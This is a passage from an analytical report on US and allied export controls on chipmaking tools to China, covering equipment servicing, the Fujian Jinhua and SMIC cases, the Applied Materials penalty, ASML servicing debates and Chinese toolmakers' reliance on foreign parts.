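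Inspection tools also last a long time. KLA's have a median life of 24 years, so many of the ones Chinese fabs bought in 2022 could work into the 2040s if the fabs can repair them. A ban on new sales does not stop SMIC from making chips with features its present tools can measure.

As with deposition tools, the machines SMIC already owns are less help with expansion. If SMIC doubles the number of wafers it processes, it must buy more tools, inspect each wafer less thoroughly or check a smaller share of them. The yield formula suggests that a fab with 0.3 fatal defects per cm² can still make a 6 cm² AI chip, but needs more than three times as many wafers per working chip as a fab with 0.1. The Chinese government can subsidise the wasted wafers, but it can't recover the time that scanners, etchers and deposition tools spent processing them.

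Moving to a smaller node is also harder, because defects that were once harmless begin to ruin chips. SMIC could still produce some working chips with its older inspection tools, but would probably take longer to reach a useful yield. The controls on these tools are therefore more likely to limit how many advanced chips China makes, and how quickly its processes improve, than to stop production entirely.

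No public measurement of the size of this effect exists. SMIC does not publish its defect densities, and its low yields could result from multi-patterning or from poor deposition and etch as much as from a lack of inspection tools. The American restrictions on general inspection tools apply mainly to advanced fabs and named companies, so many other Chinese buyers can still order from KLA.

Those other buyers include companies that could help China replace foreign equipment. Skyverse, for example, sells to Chinese makers of etch, deposition and polishing tools, who need accurate measurements to improve their machines. Losing access to good metrology would slow these companies' progress too, but the foreign tools already in China and Skyverse's growing product range make it harder to cut off that access.

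## Engineers and spare parts withdrawn from fabs in China

Foreign tools already in China still need parts and repairs, which usually come from the tools' maker. In 2018 American toolmakers withdrew this support from the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, and its new fab soon came to a standstill. In 2022 they withdrew it from SMIC's advanced fabs, but SMIC is still making 7 nm chips. The two cases differed in how far along the fabs were when the engineers left, and in who stayed to help.

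### What toolmakers do after the sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) defines servicing as installation, maintenance, repair, modification and testing. The work varies a good deal by type of tool.

The plasma in an etcher erodes the chamber as well as the wafer, thinning the ring around the wafer's edge, the plate that lets in the gas and the lining of the walls. A worn ring bends the paths of ions near the wafer's edge, so the holes etched there tilt. Technicians regularly open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts and pump the air out again. They then run test wafers until the etch rate settles and few particles appear. Each chamber behaves slightly differently afterwards, so engineers adjust its recipe (the sequence of gas flows, pressures and power settings) until its results match those of the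 other chambers.

The rings are fairly simple pieces of silicon or quartz. The electrostatic chuck, which holds the wafer in place with an electric charge and helps control its temperature, is much harder to make.

Deposition tools coat their own walls as well as the wafer, and the coating eventually flakes off onto the chips. The machine can remove much of it with a reactive gas, but technicians still have to replace shields and other parts. ALD wears out valves particularly quickly. A chamber that processes 30 wafers an hour, at 20 cycles per wafer, opens every gas valve 600 times an hour, or about five million times a year.

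Inspection tools degrade even though they contain no plasma to wear them down. Their lamps and lasers fade, ultraviolet light slowly damages their lenses, and their moving stages drift. Engineers check the tools with wafers that carry particles of known size, update the software and tune it for each new layer. Without this upkeep, an inspection tool may keep running while missing more and more defects, which is harder to notice than the bad wafers a neglected etcher usually produces.

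Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The 343 machines that China uses for advanced chips therefore need nearly 700 services a year, or about two a day. The engineers maintain the light source, correct for changes in the lens as it heats up, and realign the stages that carry the wafer and mask.

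The three American toolmakers earn much of their revenue from this work. The figures below come from their accounts for the 2024 financial year.

| Company | Total revenue ($ billion) | Service and support ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | 14.9 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Applied Materials | 27.2 | 6.2 | 23% |
| KLA | 9.8 | 2.3 | 24% |

Lam's figure includes spare parts, upgrades and some new machines for making older kinds of chips, so it overstates how much more support an etcher needs than an inspection tool. The revenue is also worldwide, and it measures what fabs choose to buy from the maker, which may be more than they need.

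The price of service is also a poor measure of the damage its loss would do. KLA's service revenue averages about $40,000 a year per installed machine, but a fab could lose far more than that in a day if a faulty inspection tool let bad wafers through.

### Fujian Jinhua, cut off before production began

When BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, the company had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of full-scale production of about 60,000 wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018).

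Applied Materials' staff left on the day of the announcement. Lam and KLA recalled their engineers, and ASML's people left within days, abandoning work on a second line. Jinhua's employees often didn't know their foreign colleagues were leaving until they had gone. NAURA kept shipping its tools, and Jinhua looked for others in Japan and South Korea, but the expansion stopped within a month.

United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), the Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, also suspended its work the day after the ban took effect. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua later returned to Taiwan, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. The same article cites a Financial Times report that production would halt by March 2019 as Jinhua ran out of imported materials. UMC shut down the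 equipment it had been using for the project at its own fab in Taiwan, according to *UMC posts first loss in decade* (Wang, 2019).

Jinhua therefore lost its toolmakers, its process developer and some of its materials within a few months, and any one of these losses might have been enough to stop it. The American action triggered all three, so the case is good evidence of what a complete cut-off can do to an unfinished fab, but weaker evidence of the effect of losing service alone.

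Jinhua did not recover quickly. In 2022 Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei engineers had arrived to help it restart production, this time to make logic chips for Huawei (summarised in Lu, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*). In February 2024, more than five years after the listing, a US judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*).

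Accounts of Jinhua's present state conflict. An anonymous post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum, claims that Jinhua is mass-producing 19 nm DRAM and plans to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. However, Sinolytics' *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* reports that Jinhua has made little progress, and Liu (2026) writes that CXMT is widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM. Both sources are more credible than the forum post. Even if the post is right, Jinhua would reach its original target about seven years late.

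### How SMIC has kept its advanced fabs running

SMIC was in a much better position when it lost American service in October 2022. It already had a working 7 nm process, trained technicians and machines that its suppliers had installed and tuned. It had also been on the Entity List for almost two years, so it had plenty of warning.

Fabs in China kept some of their foreign engineers. Applied Materials and Lam began withdrawing staff from China after the October 2022 rules, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, according to Fortune (2024). Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that employees of allied companies were still working at SMIC and Huawei sites.

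Servicing by engineers from allied countries can explain why SMIC's ASML scanners and Tokyo Electron tracks still work. It is a poor explanation for SMIC's American etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines, because a Tokyo Electron engineer would not normally have the parts, manuals or software for a Lam machine. SMIC must have maintained or replaced enough of the American tools by other means, since a 7 nm line cannot run with a step missing.

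The best public evidence that these tools can last comes from the US government. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion, and in February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that many of them were still operating. Some of these may have had Applied's help in recent years, because SMIC installed the machines at several fabs, including older ones, and Applied could still obtain licences to supply some parts.

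Some American support may also have continued for a while. McGuire reports that foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers could sell some equipment to listed fabs until December 2024, although he also describes advanced fabs as completely cut off. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* suggests that subsidiaries may have been trying to get around the US-persons rule until BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools that month.

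SMIC could also have stockpiled parts before the rules took effect. It has not published its inventory, so outsiders cannot tell how much it had or how much is left. A stockpile would be most useful for compact parts that keep well, such as silicon rings, and less useful for rubber seals, which degrade in storage.

An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers were also taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. Suppose a fab has 100 etchers, 12% break down each year because they need a part, and each one it dismantles can supply parts to repair three others. In the first year, the fab could repair nine of the 12 broken machines by dismantling the other three. At that rate, it would still have about 89 working etchers after four years.

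That calculation assumes that different parts fail on different machines. It doesn't work for a ring that wears out at the same rate on every etcher, because the dismantled machines would have worn rings too. A fab could buy an extra machine just for its rings, but it would be better off finding a Chinese supplier.

The South China Morning Post reported that after Lam suspended its support, YMTC worked with Chinese equipment makers, including a large company in Beijing, to develop replacements for parts of its Lam machines. The parts included electrostatic chucks. SMIC can probably buy many of the same replacements, though a part that works in a memory etcher may not be precise enough for a 7 nm logic process.

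Independent repair firms could also be helping, but there is little public evidence of how much work they do for SMIC. On the available evidence, allied engineers probably matter most for the scanners, while SMIC's own technicians and Chinese-made parts matter most for the American tools.

US officials seem to have accepted that Chinese fabs can maintain some tools themselves. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, said the United States was asking its allies to stop servicing certain equipment in China. The request did not cover less important equipment that Chinese companies could repair on their own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan*.

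### The cost of doing without

SMIC's yields fell in early 2025 after maintenance problems, and newly installed machines then proved faulty. The trouble lasted more than a month. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, confirmed that the company had lost revenue because it had fewer good wafers to sell, not because prices had fallen.

The Tom's Hardware article *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* links these problems to the American restrictions, noting that SMIC's engineers can do some scheduled maintenance but lack formal qualifications for it. The link is plausible, but fabs with full support also have maintenance accidents, and SMIC did not name the machines or fabs involved.

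Losing service may be a bigger problem for new tools than for old ones. According to Tom's Hardware, some of SMIC's foreign machines are standing idle because of trouble with spare parts and field service. Technicians who have looked after an etcher for years know how it behaves, whereas a new machine needs installation, testing and a recipe that matches it to the rest of the line. If SMIC has trouble with this work, a stockpile of unopened machines is less useful than it appears, and losing service would slow SMIC's expansion more than its existing production.

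Hua Hong, another logic company and China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may soon provide more evidence. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers to halt certain shipments to two of its fabs, according to Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026). Hua Hong was close to making 7 nm chips at the time, so it was further along than Jinhua had been but had less experience of advanced production than SMIC. If it reaches volume production despite the halt, Jinhua will look more like an exception.

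### South Korean fabs that need American permission

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. The US government exempted these fabs from the October 2022 restrictions, so they kept their suppliers. In 2025 the government decided to withdraw the exemptions, and that December it licensed both companies to bring in chipmaking tools for 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

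These fabs have been able to modernise. SemiWiki (2026), in a repost of a Korean article, reports that SK Hynix has converted most of its Wuxi plant from the third to the fourth generation of 10 nm-class DRAM. The plant can process 180,000–190,000 wafers a month, and about 90% of them now use the newer process. SK Hynix announced the conversion in January 2024 and completed it in two years.

Without American support, no Chinese memory maker has upgraded an advanced fab as large as SK Hynix's. But the comparison overstates how much that support matters, because SK Hynix had already developed the process in South Korea and could send experienced staff to install it, while YMTC and CXMT have to develop their processes as they go.

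A yearly licence lets Washington threaten these fabs without closing them, but carrying out the threat would be expensive for South Korea, a US ally. TrendForce expected Samsung to make 30–35% of its NAND in China in 2025, and SK Hynix to make about the same share of its DRAM and 40–45% of its NAND there. Shutting off parts and tools would also reduce the world's supply of memory and leave more of the market to YMTC and CXMT.

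The uncertainty appears to have affected some of the companies' plans. According to Korean press reports cited by TrendForce, they have shifted from upgrading the fabs to maintaining yields on older processes, and no major process change was expected at Wuxi in 2026. A commentator quoted by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, doubts that the companies can keep making memory in China in the longer term under the new arrangement.

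SK Hynix seems more confident. It has resumed work on a second NAND fab in Dalian, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026). It could start installing equipment in November 2026 and begin mass production in the first half of 2027, adding about 50,000 wafers a month. Most of that production would come after the 2026 licence expires, so SK Hynix must think Washington will renew it or the risk is worth taking.

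The Korean companies need permission only partly for technical reasons. They might be able to keep some machines running with their own engineers, as SMIC does. But they use American tools in South Korea and sell chips in the United States, so they have far more to lose than SMIC if they defy American rules.

### Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252,500,300 to settle 56 violations of US export rules involving SMIC. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and the second-largest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

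The machines were ion implanters, which change how well parts of the wafer conduct electricity. Applied normally built them in Massachusetts and shipped them straight to customers. In September 2020 BIS told Applied it needed a licence to send them to SMIC. The company applied for licences but also set up a second route. It partly built the machines in Massachusetts, sent them to its South Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts, and completed and tested them there before shipping them to China.

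Applied made 54 illegal shipments this way between March 2021 and June 2022. The other two violations were attempts. The company's trade staff had concluded that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the implanters and so made them foreign goods. That test comes from customs law, and export rules don't use it. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to its misunderstanding of the rules, but the company had begun planning the Korean route in spring 2020 because it expected restrictions on customers such as SMIC.

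The case documents are rare evidence of how much SMIC depended on a tool other than a scanner. SMIC's leaders urged Applied to hurry because a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of their Beijing fabs. Applied's managers feared losing SMIC for good. One wrote that several competitors were "knocking on their door", and the company believed that foreign rivals could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC.

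The two views are compatible. SMIC could have found another supplier, but it would have had to test the new machines and adapt its process to them, which would have delayed the expansion. A ban by one country on a tool with several makers may therefore cause months of delay but no lasting shortage.

Applied estimated that losing SMIC entirely would cost it more than $1 billion a year, so the fine amounts to about three months of that business. The settlement also includes a suspended three-year ban on exporting goods under US jurisdiction, which BIS can activate if Applied fails to pay or to complete two audits. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad during this period, so the ban is a much more serious threat than the fine.

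BIS has also pursued suppliers of much simpler goods. Kharon (2026) describes a penalty of more than $1.5 million for Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company that sold plastic brushes for chipmaking to SMIC. The company had no formal export compliance policy and told BIS it hadn't known the sales needed a licence. Parts like these are easy to ship and hard to trace through distributors, so a ban on them is probably evaded more often than a ban on whole machines.

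### Whether ASML should stop servicing China's scanners

McGuire, Fedasiuk and Torres want the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing the scanners that China uses for advanced chips. McGuire expects China's production capacity to degrade if service ends. If service continues, he thinks China may be able to keep making 7 nm chips for the foreseeable future, and Fedasiuk and Torres warn that the current scanners could keep running indefinitely.

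None of them estimates how quickly the fleet would degrade. China has far more scanners than it needs for its AI chips, so breakdowns alone might take a long time to have much effect. By the earlier estimate, about 15 scanners could print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wants in 2026. If a tenth of the working machines failed permanently each year, about 200 of the 343 would remain after five years.

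Loss of accuracy would be more serious, because every scanner drifts and SMIC could not correct the drift with parts from other machines. It would have to learn to calibrate the scanners itself, or accept lower yields on the layers that need multi-patterning.

The lithography engineer @lithos_graphein argues that a ban on service would be a disaster for the United States and its allies. He values China's immersion scanners at more than $25 billion. He expects that if ASML had to stop servicing them, Aishengna, which is building a Chinese immersion scanner, would take over the maintenance and reverse-engineer them.

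He is even more concerned about the data that the scanners record about their own operation. ASML uses this data to improve its machines, and the fabs that own the scanners cannot see it. He argues that with access to it, Aishengna could learn to develop an advanced scanner, which would make the export controls irrelevant.

The machines are in China whether or not ASML services them, and Chinese engineers have already salvaged parts from older ASML scanners for their EUV prototype. But a service contract gives fabs a reason to protect ASML's secrets, because a fab that lets a rival open its scanners risks losing ASML's help with all of them. Once ASML has left, the fab no longer has that reason and urgently needs someone else to do the repairs.

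The point about data is less certain, because ASML's departure would not by itself make the data readable to the fabs. Aishengna would have to get around ASML's software or collect its own measurements. Fedasiuk and Torres report that BIS restricted software for modifying these scanners in December 2024, but that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own. They might also succeed with the diagnostic data. Even then, Aishengna would need lenses as good as those from Zeiss, and data on how a lens behaves is far from enough to make one.

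Chiu argues nearly the opposite, that servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up China's progress on its own immersion scanners. This could happen if, for example, fabs use well-maintained ASML machines to check the output of the new Chinese ones.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon China will have a good scanner of its own. @lithos_graphein thinks that is a long way off, so he sees little urgency and a great deal to lose. If Aishengna is only a few years from success, ASML's secrets will soon be worth less, and ending service will only hurt if Washington does it soon. Aishengna planned to build just five scanners in 2026, which fits his timetable better than a shorter one, but its plans for 2027 will be a better test.

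### Does the same argument apply to etchers?

American companies have already stopped servicing etchers at advanced Chinese fabs, so there is some evidence of the effects. YMTC's work on Lam's parts fits @lithos_graphein's prediction well. After losing Lam as a supplier, YMTC invited Chinese companies to study Lam's machines, and those companies gained both knowledge and a buyer. AMEC and NAURA have grown quickly since then, but they were also growing before 2022, and Beijing has pushed fabs to buy from them, so it is hard to tell how much the American withdrawal helped.

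The secrets inside an etcher are probably less valuable to China than those inside a scanner. TSMC already uses AMEC's machines on its 5 nm lines, so AMEC has much less to learn from a Lam etcher than Aishengna has from an ASML scanner. Fabs also hold a larger share of the knowledge about etching than about lithography, because their engineers develop the etch recipes with the toolmaker and see the results on every wafer.

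By the same reasoning, ending service for etchers has a smaller benefit and a smaller risk than ending it for scanners. Chinese companies can make many of the parts, and a fab that cannot repair an etcher may be able to buy a Chinese one.

Inspection tools fall between the two. A Chinese company that maintained KLA's machines could learn a lot about optics and defect software, where Skyverse is weak. It would be less likely to get the defect examples that KLA has gathered from leading fabs elsewhere.

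### Using General Prohibition 10 against foreign service

The US-persons rule cannot stop a Dutch engineer employed by ASML from repairing a scanner in Shanghai. Chiu argues that Washington can respond under existing US export rules. McGuire explains how one of them, General Prohibition 10, could work.

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone, American or foreign, to sell, use, service or otherwise deal in goods under US jurisdiction if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with those goods, or is about to. McGuire wants BIS to issue guidance stating that every advanced Chinese fab on a particular part of the Entity List has probably acquired tools or parts illegally, or is probably making chips in violation of the rules. Any company in the world would then need a licence to service the tools in those fabs. McGuire suggests BIS could exempt countries that impose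 equivalent restrictions.

BIS has used General Prohibition 10 in a similar way before. In May 2025 it warned companies in the United States and abroad that advanced Chinese chips, including several of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, had probably been developed or made in violation of American rules (Lichtenbaum 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*).

BIS would not have to rely on probability for some machines. Applied Materials has admitted it shipped implanters to SMIC illegally, so a repair company that knowingly works on one of them could already be breaking the law. The case for covering ASML's scanners is weaker because ASML sold most of them legally under Dutch rules. BIS would have to connect them with another violation, such as an illegally supplied part or the chips the fab makes with them.

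ASML would find it hard to ignore such guidance because it depends on American suppliers such as Cymer in California, which makes light sources for its scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres suggest using this dependence more directly if diplomacy fails, by extending the foreign direct product rule to the American parts and software that ASML uses in servicing. They acknowledge that allies could see this as overreach and that China would probably retaliate.

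General Prohibition 10 would change little for Lam, Applied Materials and KLA, which have already left the advanced fabs. Among makers of etch and deposition tools, it would mainly affect Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies, whose engineers can still enter those fabs.

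## China's own toolmakers and the foreign parts they use

A Chinese fab that replaces a Lam etcher with one from AMEC may still depend on American, Japanese or Swiss companies for the parts inside it. The Select Committee on the CCP says toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. If governments blocked sales of these parts to China, they might slow AMEC and NAURA as well as the fabs.

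### The parts of an etcher

Etching takes place in a vacuum chamber, usually machined from a block of aluminium and coated to resist plasma. Pumps remove the air, and flow controllers let in a precise amount of each gas. A valve between the chamber and the pump opens or closes slightly to keep the pressure steady.

A radio-frequency (RF) generator turns the gas into plasma by driving an alternating current through it, often at 13.56 million cycles per second. Most generators work best with a load of 50 ohms, but the resistance of a plasma is usually much lower and keeps changing. In the simplest case, a plasma with resistance R reflects this share of the power back to the generator:

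((R − 50) ÷ (R + 50))²

With a load of 5 ohms, about 67% of the power would be lost. A matching network between the generator and the chamber continually adjusts its circuits to keep the load on the generator at 50 ohms.

The matching network's job is harder in advanced etchers because it must adjust as they rapidly switch the plasma between several power levels. These etchers also use more complex electrical waveforms to control how hard the ions hit the wafer, according to Yole Group's *Critical subsystems suppliers are the superstars of the semiconductor supply chain*.

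The wafer sits on an electrostatic chuck, a ceramic plate with internal electrodes and its own high-voltage supply. Technicians regularly replace the silicon, quartz or ceramic rings and plates around the chuck.

The table lists some of the main suppliers of these parts. The last column is a rough judgement, because no reliable public figures exist for Chinese companies' share of each part.

| Part | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese substitutes in 2026 |
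|---|---|---|
| Vacuum chamber | Machining firms in many countries | Good |
| RF generator and matching network | Advanced Energy, MKS (US), Comet (Switzerland), Daihen (Japan) | Usable in simpler tools, weaker for fast pulsing |
| Electrostatic chuck | Shinko Electric, NGK Insulators (Japan) | Some, including replacements for Lam's |
| Gas valves and flow controllers | Fujikin, Horiba (Japan), MKS, Brooks (US) | Some; NAURA makes flow controllers |
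| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Weak for advanced tools |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan) | Some |
| Silicon and ceramic parts | Kyocera (Japan), CoorsTek, Silfex (US) | Good for silicon, weaker for ceramics |

McGuire describes the United States and Japan as the two largest suppliers of subsystems, but there is no public breakdown of their shares by part. American companies are especially strong in RF power and Japanese ones in chucks and ceramics. Two of the most important suppliers of vacuum equipment are European, one Swiss and one British, so an agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would not cover them.

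### How much of a Chinese etcher is Chinese?

AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, has said that the company buys 60% of the parts for its etchers in China, and 80% of the parts for its MOCVD tools, which grow crystals for products such as LEDs. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer* and date from around 2024, so the shares are probably higher now.

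At about the same time, Yole Group wrote that China lacked credible subsystem suppliers. Both statements could be true, because an etcher contains many brackets, pipes, panels and machined blocks, and a company could buy all of them locally while importing every generator and vacuum valve. Yin's figure would then be little help in estimating how long AMEC could keep building etchers without foreign parts, since an etcher can't work without its generator.

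Yin also acknowledged problems with quality and reliability. A few weak parts can make a machine break down much more often. Suppose an etcher has 20 critical parts and each fails once every ten years on average. The machine then breaks down twice a year. If the maker replaces five of those parts with ones that last only two years, it will break down four times a year (15 ÷ 10 + 5 ÷ 2). The fab would notice the extra breakdowns even if the etcher cut holes as well as before.

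Li reports that late components could also delay the record orders that Chinese toolmakers have booked into 2027. It is unclear whether export controls are why the parts are late, because the AI boom has also increased worldwide demand for them.

### The Entity Listings of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS put most of China's toolmakers on the Entity List, including NAURA, Piotech, SiCarrier and the Shanghai arm of ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools, but not AMEC. Since October 2022, American companies had needed a licence to send Chinese toolmakers items for making chipmaking tools, and in 2023 BIS narrowed this requirement to items on the US control list. For companies on the Entity List, the requirement now covers anything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary pumps.

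The listings did not stop these companies from growing. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined the accounts of ten publicly traded Chinese toolmakers. Nine increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026. Their gross margins mostly did not improve, and the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Having to replace American parts may have raised their costs, but a price war would also have held down margins.

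The listings did so little visible damage partly because other countries still sell the parts. According to McGuire, allied governments restrict only components specially designed for tools that are under country-wide control. He adds that toolmakers often design their machines to accept subsystems from competing suppliers. NAURA can therefore replace an American generator with a Japanese one, though it would have to adjust and retest the machine. It is not publicly known how much of this switching has taken place.

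American parts makers might also be able to supply China from abroad, as the toolmakers did. CSIS compared the three big American toolmakers' sales in China with shipments of chipmaking tools from the United States to China. In 2016 the sales were 1.1 times the shipments, so nearly all the machines came from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, which suggests that about two thirds came from factories elsewhere. Industry sources told CSIS that some of this shift was an attempt to avoid US controls legally. Chinese customers have since also asked American and other foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains.

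### Could governments restrict the parts?

McGuire wants BIS to apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to all Chinese toolmakers, which would cut them off from allied parts. The Select Committee proposes that BIS first ask toolmakers in confidence which components matter most, and update the list of components every year. India Weekly reported that in 2026 a group of US lawmakers urged the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on all "subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously".

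Such a ban would affect foreign machines already in China as well as new Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* reports that Chinese companies use imported subcomponents to repair existing tools and study them to make copies.

A broad ban on parts would need the cooperation of more governments than a ban on tools. Suppose it required the United States, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and Germany, and each had a 90% chance of keeping its restrictions in any given year. The chance that all five kept them for five years would be about 7%, compared with 35% for two governments.

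A narrower ban might last longer, because an etcher cannot run without every essential part. Governments could choose a part that few companies make well, such as the vacuum valves in which VAT specialises, and would need the cooperation of only one or two countries. For inspection tools, the obvious choice would be high-precision optics. Yole Group names Zeiss and Jenoptik, both German, among the few capable suppliers. RF generators are a harder choice, because American companies lead but Japanese ones also make them.

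Parts are easier to stockpile than tools. A company that builds 500 etchers a year, each with four chambers and two generators per chamber, needs 4,000 generators a year and could store several years' supply in a warehouse. Small parts also pass easily through distributors, and many have uses outside chipmaking. NAURA also makes equipment for solar cells and batteries, so a supplier may not know which kind of machine its pump will end up in. CSIS's sources put that equipment at about 18% of NAURA's revenue.

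A ban on parts would therefore probably work slowly, and mostly against the more advanced tools. It would also encourage Chinese companies to make the parts themselves, just as critics say the existing controls have encouraged them to make tools.

### SiCarrier and Huawei

SiCarrier, based in Shenzhen, is trying to make nearly every kind of chipmaking tool. The city government owns it through an investment company that also owns SwaySure, PST and PXW, three chipmakers linked to Huawei. The Select Committee expects these chipmakers to use more and more of SiCarrier's machines, and to help SiCarrier learn from the foreign machines they already have.

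Putting a fab and a toolmaker under the same owner could solve a common problem for new toolmakers. A fab normally has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven machine, but the toolmaker cannot improve the machine without running wafers through it. An owner that controls both can accept losses at the fab to help the toolmaker.

The committee links SiCarrier to Zetop, which makes advanced optics, and to Cornerstone, which began making photoresists and other chemicals in 2022. Another related company, Xinkailai, makes etchers and other tools. Yuliangsheng was part of the same group, and its team has since joined the immersion-scanner project in Shanghai.

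China's toolmakers do not seem to be short of money. SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion by selling 25% of one subsidiary, which values it at about $11 billion. The committee's comparison with the $700 million in new capital that Applied Materials has raised since 2022 is misleading, because Applied has $27 billion a year in revenue and can pay for research out of its profits.

Huawei has invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019, and the committee believes the company also directs fabs and toolmakers that appear independent. Huawei keeps its spending on tools secret, and CSIS warns that its own data on Chinese research spending leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, so official accounts may understate China's effort. But SiCarrier has published little evidence of how its machines perform in volume production, and making so many kinds of tool at once could leave it with too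 few engineers for each.

### Did export controls create China's toolmakers?

Critics argue that Washington handed Lam's and Applied Materials' customers to AMEC and NAURA by keeping the two American companies out of Chinese fabs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, says American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop buying American tools. The study received funding from Applied Materials and Onto, which lose sales because of the controls.

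In the other CSIS study, Gregory Allen argues the opposite, noting that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A government roadmap from September 2015 called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm chips by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm chips by 2025. It also set deadlines of 2025 for a domestic immersion scanner and 2030 for an EUV scanner. China's main chip investment fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

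The roadmap shows what Beijing wanted, but Chinese toolmakers made little progress in the first few years after it. They had about 2% of the world market in 2017, according to I-Connect007's *Domestic Supply Chain Shuffle*, and 1.3% in 2020, according to the Select Committee. Their share more than doubled to 3.2% in 2023. The two sources may define the market differently, so the fall before 2020 may not be real. The later growth came after Washington had cut off Jinhua and restricted Huawei and SMIC, which fits the critics' account, but it also came during a boom in Chinese fab construction.

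Allen's second piece of evidence is research spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers. It grew very fast both before and after October 2022, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom, one would expect growth to have sped up. TrendForce reports a similarly long run of growth at AMEC, whose revenue from plasma etchers rose by more than 50% a year between 2019 and 2024.

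However, 2022 is a late starting point for this test. Washington's 2018 ban on selling American chips to ZTE alarmed Chinese leaders, and YMTC began replacing American tools the next year, so some of the rapid growth before 2022 could be a response to earlier controls. Allen accepts that the earlier controls raised demand for Chinese tools, but he thinks the later rules added little to already strong demand while making American parts and expertise harder to get. Another explanation he offers for the slowdown is that fabs were busy stockpiling foreign machines.

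His third argument concerns industries that faced no such controls. China came to dominate both solar cells and the equipment for making them. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors, and more than 95% of the parts in the cars it builds in Shanghai are local. Before October 2022, foreign chip toolmakers also passed on knowledge by training customers and sometimes doing contract research on advanced processes. So free trade can speed up substitution too, though chipmaking tools are much harder to copy than solar panels.

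Lithography is a better comparison because it is part of the same industry. The EUV ban has been in force since 2019, longer than any other country-wide control on advanced tools, yet Chinese companies had only 0.2% of world lithography sales in 2025. Controls can bring a domestic toolmaker customers, but demand alone is not enough to produce a working scanner. Chinese companies have done far better in etching and deposition, where the technology is more accessible.

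Allen compares the tools to nuclear submarines. If the United States offered to sell China as many as it wanted, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. The comparison fits the Chinese government better than it fits fab managers, who want working chips and would usually choose the better machine. The controls made foreign supply unreliable, which gave managers a reason to try Chinese machines. CSET expects the controls to lead more fabs to develop tools jointly with domestic suppliers.

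Beijing has since added its own pressure through a 50% rule on domestic equipment, which is reportedly a condition for approval of fab expansions, according to van Gerven. Even so, AMEC's Yin and SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, went on state television in May 2026 to ask fabs to give Chinese tools more time on working production lines, as Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* reports. Their appeal suggests that fabs were not yet eager to use these tools.

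Industry insiders told Yicai Global that American-led restrictions had sped up the growth of China's chipmaking equipment industry (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, 2026). They also said the market was overcrowded. Wang Zhiyue, who runs an equipment trade association, said about ten companies were developing lithography machines, and often more than ten or even 20 were working on each of the other types of tool. Many offer similar products and compete through price wars.

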